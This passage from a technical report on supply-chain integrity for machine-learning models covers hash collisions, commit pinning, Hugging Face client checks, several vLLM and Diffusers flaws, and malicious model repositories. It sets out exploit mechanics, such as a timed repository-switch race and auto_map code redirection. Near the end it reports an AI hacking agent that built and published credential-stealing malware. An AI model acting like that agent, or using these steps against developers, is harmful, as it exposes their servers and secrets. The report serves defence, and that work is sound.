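An attacker who starts with somebody else's file b and looks for a different file with the same hash is looking for a second preimage. For a well-designed hash of n bits, each attempt has a 1 in 2^n chance of success, so the search takes about 2^n attempts.

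An attacker who can choose both files needs only to find two different files with the same hash, which is called a collision. Among q files there are about q²/2 pairs. With an n-bit hash, each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^n, so a collision becomes likely once q is near 2^(n/2). For SHA-256, that means about 2^128 hashes, compared with 2^256 to match a given file, but this is still far beyond any computer.

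| Identifier | Bits | Second preimage by trial and error | Collision by trial and error | Practical collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 digits of a commit hash | 28 | 2^28 | 2^14 | Yes |
| First 16 digits of a commit hash | 64 | 2^64 | 2^32 | Yes |
| MD5 | 128 | 2^128 | 2^64 | Yes, through flaws in its design |
| SHA-1 (full commit hash) | 160 | 2^160 | 2^80 | Yes, at considerable cost |
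| SHA-256 | 256 | 2^256 | 2^128 | None known |

An attacker who wants to replace a publisher's existing weights without changing their hash needs a second preimage, but a malicious publisher needs only a collision. The publisher can prepare harmless and harmful files with the same hash, release the harmless one for people to test and pin, and later serve the harmful one. The random-looking bytes that a collision requires would be hard to notice among the billions of numbers in a weight file.

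In 2005, the cryptographers John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier showed that second preimages are easier to find for very long files when the hash is built like SHA-1 or SHA-256. For a 64 GB weight file, their method would reduce the work for SHA-256 from 2^256 to about 2^227 operations, which makes no practical difference.

An ordinary laptop can produce an MD5 collision in seconds, but nobody has a practical way to find a second preimage. Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications with its models, has a command that recomputes the MD5 hashes of downloaded model files and compares them with a checklist, according to the source code in *verify download*. This check will catch a damaged download and should catch a stranger's replacement if the stranger can't edit the checklist, but it can't protect users from someone who made both versions of a file.

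### SHA-1 collisions and Git

Git's original hash function is SHA-1, which designers of new systems have avoided for years. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. They needed about 2^63 SHA-1 computations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than trial and error would take. Their method required the two files to begin with the same bytes.

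In January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin removed that restriction. They took two different beginnings and computed blocks of data to append to each so that both results had the same hash, which cryptographers call a chosen-prefix collision. They used it to create two encryption keys with different owners' names, so a signature certifying one key was also valid for the other. The computation took two months on 900 graphics processors and cost about $75,000.

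The second result matters more for Git. A commit begins with the hash of a folder listing, so a malicious publisher would want two commits with the same hash but different beginnings, one leading to good files and one to bad files. The publisher could, in principle, hide the extra blocks in the commit message. A Git repository keeps only one object for each hash, so the publisher would have to wait until people had pinned the good commit, delete the repository, and upload the bad commit to a new repository with the same name. Even someone using the full commit hash would then get the wrong files. Neither research team did this to a repository, and neither found a second preimage, so their methods don't let a stranger replace an honest publisher's commit.

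Git 2.13, released in May 2017 within months of the first SHA-1 collision, introduced a check that is still on by default. It looks for the traces that collision attacks leave in a file, and Git stops with an error if it finds them. The check recognises known families of attack, so a new technique might get past it, but a publisher can no longer rely on the published methods against a host that uses it.

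The lasting solution is a stronger hash. Git has supported repositories based on SHA-256 since 2020, but Ginesin describes the move away from SHA-1 as still under way in July 2026. Switching is slow because every commit gets a new hash, and hosts and other tools have to accept hashes of 64 characters where they used to expect 40. Rapaport and colleagues recommend that build tools pin to commit hashes, and for most projects that still means SHA-1. Most attackers would have little reason to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a collision when many users don't pin at all.

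### Short hashes and names that look like hashes

Seven hexadecimal digits have only 16^7, or 268,435,456, possible values. An attacker can write a malicious commit and keep changing a number in its message until the first seven digits of the hash match those a developer recorded. A computer that tries ten million versions a second would need about 27 seconds on average. Matching sixteen digits would take about 2^64 attempts, close to the number needed for the 2017 collision, so a well-funded attacker could do that too.

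If a repository contains both the original commit and the attacker's, Git reports that the short hash is ambiguous. But an attacker who takes over an account can leave the original out of the new repository, so the short hash matches only the malicious commit. In its documentation, Hugging Face asks for the full hash, but a comment in its *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from a version before 1.0, lists truncated hashes, along with branches and tags, among the revisions that the client may have to look up.

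Git allows a branch or tag name to look like a hash, even a full one of 40 hexadecimal characters. When a command needs a commit, Git normally treats a 40-character string as a hash and ignores any branch with that name. The `checkout` command is an exception because it looks for a local branch first. If a repository's default branch has such a name, cloning the repository creates that branch locally, and a script that then checks out the supposed hash gets whatever the branch points to. Git generally gives branches and tags priority over shortened hashes.

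GitHub prevents the 40-character version by rejecting branches and tags that look like full commit hashes. Hugging Face's command-line guide describes how to create branches and tags but doesn't mention such a rule. The older version of the client wouldn't raise an error if it requested one 40-character string and the hub returned a different commit. It would treat the string as a branch or tag and save it in `refs`. A script can detect the mismatch by comparing the commit it requested with the one it received, which appears in the downloaded file's path in Hugging Face's cache.

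### One commit with several valid hashes

Pinning requires each hash to lead to only one set of files, but it still works if the same files have more than one hash, as can happen with signed commits. A commit's hash covers the folder listing, the previous commits, the author's details, the message and any signature. The signature covers everything except itself, so rewriting it in another valid form gives the commit a new hash without changing its files or other details.

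Swapping s for n − s does this for ECDSA signatures, and Ginesin found ways to do it for the other main types. RSA and EdDSA signatures usually come in a package with space for unprotected notes, where Ginesin adds a note that software must ignore. For S/MIME, a format often used for signing email, he rewrites a length field in a longer form, much like writing 32 as 032. Git's own verification command accepts the altered ECDSA, RSA and EdDSA signatures, while a strict local checker rejects the altered S/MIME signature. GitHub accepted all of them and gave each new commit its own "Verified" badge.

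An attacker can make a twin of only the most recent signed commit without breaking other signatures. Each commit contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an older commit means rewriting every later one, which invalidates the signatures on those later commits. Ginesin reported the problem to Git's developers in January 2026 and to GitHub in March, and neither had fixed it when he published his findings.

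A blocklist of commit hashes works only if each set of files has just one hash, so it misses the twin. A pin doesn't rely on that, so it still leads to the original commit. Moving Git to SHA-256 won't change either result, because creating the twin doesn't involve a collision.

The twins can still confuse people who maintain pins. A developer who regenerates a list of dependencies from an attacker's mirror may record the twin's hash, which won't match the one a security team reviewed even though the files are identical. Blocklists of weight files have a similar weakness even when no signatures are involved, because an attacker can change one unimportant number in a malicious model and get a new SHA-256 hash.

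### From the commit hash to the weights

The third premise requires the client to recompute the hash, and a commit hash doesn't come directly from the weights. Git connects the two through a chain:

1. The commit hash is the SHA-1 of the commit, which contains the hash of a folder listing called a tree.
2. The tree contains the name and SHA-1 hash of each file, or of another tree for each subfolder.
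3. For large files, the repository traditionally holds only a pointer file, a few lines of text with the real file's size and SHA-256 hash.
4. The weights themselves are in separate storage, under a system called Git LFS (Large File Storage).

To check downloaded weights against a commit hash, a client has to fetch the commit, the trees and the pointer file, recompute the hash of each one, and then compute the SHA-256 of the weights. If it skips any of these checks, the host can replace the unchecked object. Small files such as configuration and Python code have no pointer, so only SHA-1 protects them.

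When someone clones a repository, Git computes the hashes of the commits, trees and small files it receives, and Git LFS checks each large file against its pointer. The same 40-character hash can therefore be a client-checked pin in Git and a host-resolved pin in a tool that doesn't check the chain of hashes.

### What Hugging Face's Python client checks

Before a download, the hub sends Hugging Face's Python client the file's details, including its commit hash, size and content identifier. The identifier is a SHA-256 hash for files in large-file storage and a Git SHA-1 hash for the others. This reply doesn't contain the commit or its trees, so the client can't use it to recompute the commit hash. The client relies on the hub to match the file to the right commit.

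The client could still hash the file and compare the result with the identifier, but in the version before 1.0, the ordinary download function compares only the size. A mismatch produces the error "Consistency check failed". A user who had trouble downloading DeepSeek-V3 posted this error in *Solving Interrupted Downloads of Large Models on Hugging Face*, and the message refers to the file's expected size. A replacement with the same number of bytes would pass, and altered weights are usually the same size as the originals because they have the same number of parameters.

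The client saves each large file in its cache under the SHA-256 hash that the hub supplied. The filename doesn't show that the client checked the file's contents, although it can look like the result of a check. The client also doesn't recheck a cached file's contents when a developer requests it by full commit hash, so someone who can write to a shared cache could change the weights after a clean download.

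The current code may do more, since the library had reached version 1.25.1 by 27 July 2026 (Hugging Face, *huggingface-hub 1.25.1*, 2026), but the documentation for Xet, Hugging Face's newer storage system, gives little reason to assume so. Xet divides files into chunks and packs the chunks into larger blocks called xorbs, so it can store a chunk once even if many files contain it. Chunks, xorbs and complete files all have hashes. To download a file, the client sends the file's Xet hash to the server and receives a list of the chunks it needs and their locations. It then downloads and decompresses the chunks and joins them in order.

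Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires the client to reject data if the decompressed length is wrong, but none of its listed steps includes checking a hash. *XET* (Denis, 2026), a proposed technical specification of the system, says that software "SHOULD verify hashes when possible", which in such specifications is a recommendation that developers can set aside for good reason. Hugging Face's own software may verify hashes, but the protocol doesn't guarantee it.

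The table compares the older Python client with a Git clone that uses Git LFS.

| Link in the chain | Hash | Python client before 1.0 | Git with Git LFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit hash to commit | SHA-1 | Takes the hub's word | Recomputes the hash |
| Commit to folder listing | SHA-1 | Takes the hub's word | Recomputes the hash |
| Listing to small file or pointer | SHA-1 | Takes the hub's word, checks size of small files | Recomputes the hash |
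| Pointer to weights | SHA-256 | Takes the hub's word, checks size | Recomputes the hash |

### The verify command and its limits

Hugging Face has a separate command, `hf cache verify`, that compares files on disk with the checksums on the hub. It works on the cache or on an ordinary folder, and users can specify a commit. If a file doesn't match, the command lists it and exits with an error code, so an automated pipeline can stop there. An independent Rust client has a similar function, described in *hf_fetch_model/cache.rs*, that rechecks the SHA-256 hashes of cached files.

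The command helps detect damaged downloads, changes to a shared disk and a delivery server that sends the wrong bytes. It doesn't let the client independently check files against a commit hash, because it gets the expected checksums from the hub at the time of the check. Someone who controls the hub can therefore send altered weights along with checksums that match them. By default, the command only warns about missing or extra files. A pipeline that runs code from the folder could run an extra Python file, so a strict pipeline should use the options that turn these warnings into errors.

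A team can avoid relying on the hub by computing the SHA-256 hash of every file it has tested, storing the list with its own code and checking the files just before loading them. This covers small files as well as weights and avoids SHA-1. Hashing even a large model usually takes only minutes. If the team checks a file only at download and loads it a month later from a disk that others can write to, the team won't detect any changes made in between.

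### Container images and Python packages

Container tools already work this way. A developer can refer to an image by its digest, written as `model-server@sha256:` followed by 64 hexadecimal digits. The digest is the hash of a manifest, a short file that lists the hashes of the image's configuration and layers. When the usual tools download the manifest, they recompute its hash and then check each layer against the manifest. This is a chain of hashes like Git's, but it uses SHA-256 throughout, and the client checks every hash by default. If the registry sends a different image, the client reports an error.

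Python's installer, pip, has a hash-checking mode that developers have to turn on. The list of packages gives an exact version and at least one hash for each package, and pip rejects any file whose hash isn't listed. Once one package has a hash, pip requires hashes for all of them, including dependencies. Without that rule, an attacker could replace a dependency without changing the package that needs it.

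Ristea and Mavroudis describe this kind of check as tying a version to its content rather than to a registry's record. Pip's hash-checking mode also rejects files that a maintainer adds to a PyPI release after the developer made the list of hashes. An exact version number alone would let those files through. PyPI publishes a hash for each file, which pip can use to detect a damaged download, but whoever controls the registry can change both the file and its hash.

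## Loads that are only partly pinned

A hash check covers only the files that a developer has pinned, and a single load often fetches others. A call to `from_pretrained` may read a configuration file that names a second repository, then download Python code from that repository. If the developer has pinned only the first repository, the pin fixes the configuration file, including the second repository's name, but not the code that the name resolves to.

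Container images avoid this problem because each manifest lists its layers by hash. A model's configuration file normally refers to other repositories by name, so pinning the model to a hash does not fix the contents of those repositories.

### Complete pinning

A load is completely pinned if every reference it reaches, directly or through another file, is pinned. To check this, a developer can list the names in their own code, open the files those names lead to, add any names they find there, and continue until no new ones turn up. A single mutable name may put more than one file at risk, because whoever controls the name can supply a file that contains new references.

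Pip's hash-checking mode requires every Python package to be pinned. Transformers doesn't appear to have a comparable mode that stops a load when a reference is unpinned, so developers have to find the references on their own.

### Eight references in one pipeline

Suppose a fictional company, Harbour Translations, translates shipping documents. Every night, a GitHub workflow starts a container, installs a Python package for reading scanned pages, loads a translation model and tests it on an evaluation dataset. If the score is high enough, a build action creates the server image that customers will use the next day.

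The model comes from AIOrg/Translator_v1. This repository contains a 50 MB adapter, a small set of trained changes that the software applies to another publisher's 14 GB base model. The pipeline has eight references, and the company starts by pinning only AIOrg/Translator_v1.

| Reference | Where the name appears | What someone who rebinds it can do | Pin that prevents this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository, `AIOrg/Translator_v1` | Company's script | Nothing, because the company has pinned it | Full commit hash in `revision` |
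| Custom code, `AIOrg/translator-code` | Model's configuration file | Run any Python code in the container | Full commit hash in `code_revision` |
| Tokenizer, `LangTools/tokenizer` | Company's script | Swap vocabulary entries, so the model receives the wrong words | Full commit hash in the tokenizer's own `revision` |
| Base model, `BigLab/Base-7B` | Adapter's configuration file | Replace nearly all the weights | Full commit hash when loading the base model |
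| Evaluation dataset, `OpenBench/shipping-test` | Company's script | Let a bad model pass the test | Full commit hash in the dataset's `revision` |
| Container image, `model-server:latest` | Workflow file | Replace every library the pipeline uses | SHA-256 digest |
| Python package, `page-reader` | Workflow file | Run code when the workflow installs or imports it | Exact version and hash, including dependencies |
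| Build action, `ship-tools/build@v2` | Workflow file | Steal the workflow's secrets or alter the finished image | Full commit hash |

The company's one pin covers 50 MB of about 14,050 MB of weights, or 0.4%. Someone who controls BigLab/Base-7B could replace the other 99.6% with weights that mistranslate the names of dangerous chemicals. The adapter would still fit if the layers kept their names and dimensions.

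A changed evaluation dataset can't alter the model, but the company uses the score to decide whether to release it. An attacker who had altered the base model might therefore also try to remove the test sentences that would expose the change.

The container image needs particular attention because it includes the copy of Transformers that sends the commit hash to the hub. Someone who rebinds `latest` could supply a copy that ignores `revision`, and then the model's pin would have no effect. The build action is also a serious risk, as the tj-actions attack showed. A team that can't pin everything at once should probably start with the references that supply code, because an attacker can use any of them to get around the other pins.

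If each of eight references had a 1% chance of a malicious change in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such change would be 7.7% with no pins (1 − 0.99⁸) and 6.8% with one pin (1 − 0.99⁷). The 1% is invented, and real references differ in risk and often share an owner, but pinning one of eight will usually leave most of the risk in place.

If the company pins all eight references and the hosts answer honestly, each reference will return its original files or fail, even if a name is later changed. Two of the names appear in files that AIOrg wrote, so the company can't add pins there. It has to supply the code's commit through a setting, and load the base model separately at a fixed commit before applying the adapter. It could also copy the code, tokenizer and both sets of weights into one repository of its own and edit the configuration to use the local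 copies, which would leave fewer references to maintain.

Eight pins are enough only if none of the pinned files refers to anything else by a mutable name. Old versions of trivy-action failed this test because they called a second action by a tag, and a dataset that lists web addresses would fail it too.

### How `revision`, `code_revision` and `auto_map` interact

The custom code is the easiest of the eight references to leave unpinned by mistake. When a model needs code that Transformers doesn't include, its configuration file can name the Python class to load in an `auto_map` entry. The value `modeling.TranslatorModel` means the class `TranslatorModel` in the file `modeling.py` in the same repository. If the code is in another repository, the value begins with that repository's name and two hyphens, as in `AIOrg/translator-code--modeling.TranslatorModel`, but the entry has no place for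 a commit hash.

Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* lists `main` as the default for `revision`. A separate setting, `code_revision`, has the same default and selects the version of the code when it is in a different repository from the rest of the model. Transformers applies `revision` to the code only if the code is in the model's own repository. Applying a model's commit hash to another repository wouldn't make sense, because that repository wouldn't normally contain the commit.

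The table shows which versions a developer should get with each combination of settings.

| Settings | Weights | Code in the model's repository | Code in another repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Newest on `main` | Newest on `main` | Newest on `main` |
| `revision` set to a commit hash | Pinned | Pinned | Newest on `main` |
| `code_revision` set to a commit hash | Newest on `main` | Pinned | Pinned |
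| Both set to commit hashes | Pinned | Pinned | Pinned |

The second row is the dangerous one because the developer has followed the usual advice and still receives new code. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends loading a custom model from a specific commit "to avoid loading model code that may have changed". Its example sets `trust_remote_code=True` and `revision`, which is enough when the code is in the same repository as the weights. The guide doesn't mention `code_revision`, so a developer who copied the example for AIOrg/Translator_v1 would leave `AIOrg/translator-code` unpinned.

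Even `code_revision` can't pin code from two repositories, because it holds only one value. If `auto_map` took the configuration class from one repository and the model class from another, the developer would have to copy the code into one repository before pinning it.

A developer can check for this by opening `config.json` at the pinned commit and looking for two hyphens in the `auto_map` values. Tokenizers and image processors can have `auto_map` entries in their own configuration files, and these need the same check.

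### Pins and trust settings that vLLM didn't pass on

A developer can set both values correctly and still load unpinned files if the software doesn't pass them to every function that downloads files. This happened in vLLM, open-source software that many companies use to run language models on their own servers. vLLM has a `--revision` option for the model and a `--code-revision` option for custom code. The function that loads custom code takes the two as separate arguments, both empty by default.

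Before version 0.22.0, neither option applied to every file that vLLM loaded. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code, weights* reproduces the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-47155. The advisory says that vLLM should have loaded every file that was part of a model from the pinned revision, unless it offered and enforced a separate pin for that file. This rule is complete pinning applied to a single model.

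The clearest failure involved Kimi-Audio, a speech-processing model. Its repository has a subfolder, `whisper-large-v3`, with the configuration and weights of the part that handles sound. vLLM loaded the main weights from the commit the operator had chosen, but loaded the subfolder from the repository's default branch. A list of the repositories involved wouldn't have revealed the problem, because both loads used the same one.

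If the publisher had updated that subfolder, an operator could have run reviewed language weights with unreviewed audio weights, even though the recorded revision hadn't changed. Going back to an earlier revision after an incident wouldn't have restored the old audio weights.

The advisory lists several other gaps. vLLM ignored `--code-revision` when it imported custom code from an `auto_map` entry that pointed to another repository. It also ignored the model's pin when a user requested a single GGUF file (a format for compressed weights) and when it loaded the image processor for Kimi-K2.5. For BGE-M3, a model used in text search, it loaded two additional sets of weights from the default branch.

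OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10. The advisory doesn't claim that anyone exploited it, and an attacker would have needed a way to change the model's repository. But operators usually pin a model to protect against such changes.

vLLM had also failed to apply `trust_remote_code`. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, versions before 0.11.1 contained a configuration class that followed `auto_map` and ran the code it found, even if the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`. Debian's *CVE-2025-66448* describes how an attacker could use this. The attacker publishes a harmless-looking repository whose `auto_map` entry leads to a second, malicious one. Someone who examined only the repository they had asked for would find no malicious code there.

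Two more flaws of this kind followed. Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* describes how vLLM ran code from `auto_map` entries at start-up without checking the `trust_remote_code` setting. Nixpkgs Security Tracker's *NIXPKGS-2026-0078* (2026) lists versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0 as affected. In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) reported that two model files hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True`, which overrode the user's choice. The earlier fixes were in place but covered other code paths. Version 0.18.0 fixed the two files.

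One of these files loaded the Kimi-K2.5 image processor, which also appears in the advisory about pins. In the faulty line, vLLM passed the model's name and permission to run remote code, but no revision, so an operator who had pinned the model and refused remote code could still have run whatever processor code was on `main`.

These flaws all occur because vLLM relies on programmers to write code that passes each setting from one function to the next, and they can leave one out whenever they add a model file. Fixing individual omissions doesn't prevent new ones. A check at the point where the library imports code would be more dependable, because all custom code has to pass through that point. Hugging Face made this change in another library, Diffusers, after researchers found several ways around its earlier check.

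### The race in Diffusers

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for running diffusion models, which generate images, video and audio. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reports that people download Diffusers about seven million times a month. Like Transformers, the library does not run code from a model's repository unless the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, found a flaw, CVE-2026-45804, that let an attacker bypass this restriction by changing the repository during the load.

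A model for Diffusers has a file called `model_index.json`, which names the class that runs it. If the name is plain text, such as `"FluxPipeline"`, Diffusers uses its own built-in class. If the value is a list, such as `["pipeline", "FluxPipeline"]`, Diffusers looks for the class in a file called `pipeline.py` in the model's repository. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) gives the sequence of an attack on a user who hasn't set a revision:

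1. Diffusers requests `model_index.json` on its own. The hub resolves `main` to commit A, in which the class name is plain text.
2. Diffusers checks this file for custom code, finds none and continues.
3. The attacker pushes commit B, which changes the class name to a list and adds a malicious `pipeline.py`. The branch `main` now points to commit B.
4. Diffusers calls `snapshot_download` to fetch the rest of the model. The hub resolves `main` again, and this time returns the files from commit B.
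5. Diffusers reads `model_index.json` again from the downloaded folder, finds the list and imports `pipeline.py` without another check.

The attacker's code runs at the last step, and the call returns a working model without an error. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the program checks one thing and later uses another. `snapshot_download` correctly took all its files from a single commit, but Diffusers had based its decision on a file from an earlier commit.

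Zaban and Shani measured about 0.3 seconds between the two requests. The OSV advisory gives about 0.5 seconds, so the gap probably depends on the machine and the connection. An attacker can't normally tell when a particular person will start a download, but both accounts describe how an attacker could change a popular repository back and forth until some downloads fall in the gap.

If new downloads start at a steady rate of λ per second and the gap lasts w seconds, each switch to the malicious commit should catch about λw downloads. A model with 100,000 new downloads a day has λ = 100,000/86,400, or about 1.16 per second. With w = 0.3, each switch would catch 0.35 downloads on average, or about one victim for every three switches. For a model with 1,000 new downloads a day, an attacker would need about 290 switches per victim.

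The attack would also leave signs, because any download started while `main` pointed to the malicious commit would fail the check with an error naming `pipeline.py`. If the commit stayed in place for one second each time, about three people would see that error for every victim. An attacker would want to revert each change quickly, but might still attract complaints.

Neither account reports a timed attack on a live repository. In the published demonstration, the researchers paused Diffusers between the two requests and changed the repository by hand. This shows that the flaw existed, but not how well the attack would work in practice. People who already had all the expected files in their cache were safe, because Diffusers then skipped the second request.

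### Why a commit pin closes the race

The attack works only if the same name returns different files in the two requests, so that r(`main`, t₁) and r(`main`, t₂) differ. If the user gives commit A's full hash as the revision, Diffusers sends that hash in both requests, and both return commit A even if the attacker moves `main` to commit B between them. If the user had pinned commit B by mistake, the check would find the custom code and stop the load.

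A host-resolved pin is enough here, because the attacker doesn't control the hub, but a movable tag isn't.

Diffusers could have protected users who hadn't pinned a revision in the same way, by taking the commit hash from the hub's first response and using it in the second request. Transformers usually does this, but Zaban and Shani found cases where it doesn't pass the hash on when it downloads custom code. In those cases, an attacker could add malicious code after the library had read the configuration. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new version of the code file, but still runs it. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

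This flaw seems less serious than the one in Diffusers, because it affects only people who have set `trust_remote_code=True`. Without a pin, those people accept whatever code is on `main` when they load the model, so an attacker who can change `main` doesn't need precise timing. The flaw matters most to someone who reads the code just before loading the model and assumes the library will run the same version.

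### Two related flaws that a pin doesn't fix

Hugging Face fixed two other flaws in the same release of Diffusers. Both also let code run without the user's permission, but neither required a repository to change, so pinning a commit wouldn't have removed them.

CVE-2026-44513 covers three cases in which Diffusers checked for custom code in the wrong place or didn't check at all. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains that the `custom_pipeline` setting lets users load a model from one repository and its pipeline code from another. Diffusers looked for the code file only in the model's repository, so it missed the file in the other repository, then downloaded and ran it. Pinning both repositories would have kept the files the same, but the check would still have failed every time.

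In the other two cases, the user loads a model from a folder on their own disk. The check was part of the download function, which Diffusers doesn't call for a local folder, so Diffusers would run code without the check. That code could be pipeline code from a repository named in `custom_pipeline`, or a Python file already in the folder, such as `unet/my_unet_model.py`. This is awkward for careful teams, because downloading a model once and loading it from disk is otherwise a good way to keep it from changing.

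CVE-2026-44827 came from a small programming error. If a user doesn't name a custom pipeline, Python stores the value `None`. The loading function added `.py` to this value and looked for a file called `None.py`. The earlier check correctly treated `None` as no custom pipeline, so it didn't look for that file. An attacker only had to put malicious code in a file with that name.

The attack is hard to notice because `model_index.json` can be the same as in a normal model. In an example from GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026), `None.py` defines a class based on the built-in `FluxPipeline`, so the model still generates images as usual. The only visible clue is the extra file. If the developer pins a commit that already contains it, they will get the malicious file every time.

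A pin can still protect some users from this flaw. If a trusted publisher's repository is clean in January and a thief adds `None.py` in March, a user pinned to the January commit won't receive the file. But the pin doesn't repair the faulty check, so the user would be exposed after moving to a newer commit.

Users therefore needed to upgrade to Diffusers 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released on 30 April 2026, according to Zaban and Shani. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May.) This version checks permission at the point of loading, in the function that fetches all custom code, whether from the hub or a local folder. This fixes all three CVEs. For people who couldn't upgrade immediately, the OSV advisory recommended searching local model folders for unexpected Python files, but described this as a mitigation, not a fix.

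Pinning can also delay security fixes. A company that had pinned Diffusers to version 0.37.1 kept all three flaws until someone changed the pin.

### Pinned code that downloads something else

Even with correct software and a pin on every repository, a pipeline can change its behaviour if the pinned code downloads another file when it runs. Suppose the custom code that Harbour Translations has pinned includes this line, which loads a list of port names each time the server starts:

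```python
ports = requests.get("https://data.example.org/ports.json").json()
```

The commit hash fixes this line, including the address, but not the file at that address. The address is therefore a ninth reference, and it is not pinned. If the website's owner changes the list, the translations will change even though all eight pins still match. If the domain expires, someone else can buy it and supply a different list.

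The possible harm depends on what the code does with the file. A false list of ports might send a container to Birmingham in Alabama instead of Birmingham in England. If the code downloads Python and executes it, whoever controls the address can run any code on the server. A reviewer might approve such a download because the script is harmless at the time of the review.

If the file isn't supposed to change, the best solution is to put it in the repository, where the existing pin covers it. The code can also contain the file's expected hash and check each download against it:

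```python
data = requests.get("https://data.example.org/ports.json").content
if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != EXPECTED_HASH:
    raise ValueError("ports.json has changed")
ports = json.loads(data)
```

The commit hash covers the value of `EXPECTED_HASH`, and that value identifies the file, so the chain of hashes now includes the download. A fixed hash doesn't work for data that has to stay current, such as a list of port closures or the answer from a commercial model's API. The developer has to treat that data as untrusted input and limit what it can affect.

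Reading the code won't always reveal such downloads. The address may be in a dependency, or the program may assemble it from pieces of text or make the request only after a certain date. Rice's theorem implies that no automatic tool can determine for every program whether it will ever contact the network.

Blocking the downloads is easier than finding them all. A team can fetch and check every file it expects to need, cut off all outgoing connections from the container or machine, and then load the model. Any file the team missed will usually cause an error. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` isn't enough, because it affects only Hugging Face's own client, and custom code can make requests without that client.

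The team should also keep the block in place after the test, since some code may not try to download anything until the server has been running for weeks. A translation server has to accept and answer customers' requests, but it often doesn't need to open new connections of its own. If it needs one outside service, the team can allow that address alone, which leaves only one unpinned reference, and the team knows about it.

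## What a hash cannot say about origin or safety

A pipeline can pin every file it loads, check every hash and still run a model that somebody built to steal passwords. A matching hash establishes integrity, meaning that the bytes are the same ones others have tested. Someone choosing a model also needs to know who made it and whether it is safe to use. Who made it is a question of authenticity, meaning that the bytes come from their claimed source, and of provenance, a verifiable record of how, from what and by whom an artifact was made. Whether it is safe depends on what the file does when someone uses it.

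Integrity is easy to confuse with origin or safety because developers usually have other reasons to trust a file whose hash they check. When a developer pins a well-known model that thousands of people have used for a year, that trust comes from the publisher's reputation and those users' experience. A hash from a repository that a stranger created yesterday looks the same, but the developer has neither reason to trust that model.

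### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its repository is openai/privacy-filter. By 7 May, a different repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) identified it as malicious, and Hugging Face removed it.

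The attacker had registered a new, plausible-looking name rather than taking over an existing one, as in Model Namespace Reuse. The description copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's PDF. It differed only where it told users to download the repository and run a script.

That script, `loader.py`, first pretended to train a model. It then called `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, which verified nothing. The function switched off the security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led to a program that collected browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

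The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake and weaker evidence that the downloads were. Download and like counts don't show that other people have examined a model. Nobody has published a count of real victims.

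Someone who pinned the commit hash on 6 May would have received the same malicious `loader.py` on every later download, and a client that checked the pin would have found a match each time. The malware's behavior could still have changed, because the attacker could replace the command at the outside address without touching the repository. Looking up the model's address on OpenAI's own website would have exposed the copy.

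### Other repositories that were malicious from the start

The same trick works with smaller models and less publicity. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that Pluto Security traced to September 2026. Attackers used seven Hugging Face accounts to publish 31 repositories, most of them disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of open language models. If a user had set `trust_remote_code=True`, malicious Python code ran before any weights loaded.

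The most popular of these, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's hardware and restarted itself whenever someone stopped it. The page showed 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though Pluto Security warns that this isn't a count of infected servers. Better evidence that some of the attacks worked is the roughly $5,000 that the attacker's main wallet had received. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 new repositories appeared within days.

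In another case, an AI agent seems to have carried out most of the attack. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, a report by the security company JFrog. On 24 November 2026, a new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, whose configuration used `auto_map` to load the attacker's Python files. The code collected passwords and access tokens from the server and saved them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled.

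Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it. It published the agent's API key and database password, which let JFrog identify the agent as ARTEX, a hacking tool running on GPT-5.4. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, this time with no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

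ThreatRoundup advises users to read a model's Python files before they set `trust_remote_code=True`, and to pin the commit. Reading the files first matters because the pin only ensures that the same code runs later, even if that code includes the credential stealer.

### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports that a larger scan two days later covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and one person can download a model several times or never run it.

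All five used the compressed GGUF format, which is popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file usually includes a chat template, a short program that puts the conversation into the format the model expects. Users rarely see the template, but it can add text to any prompt.

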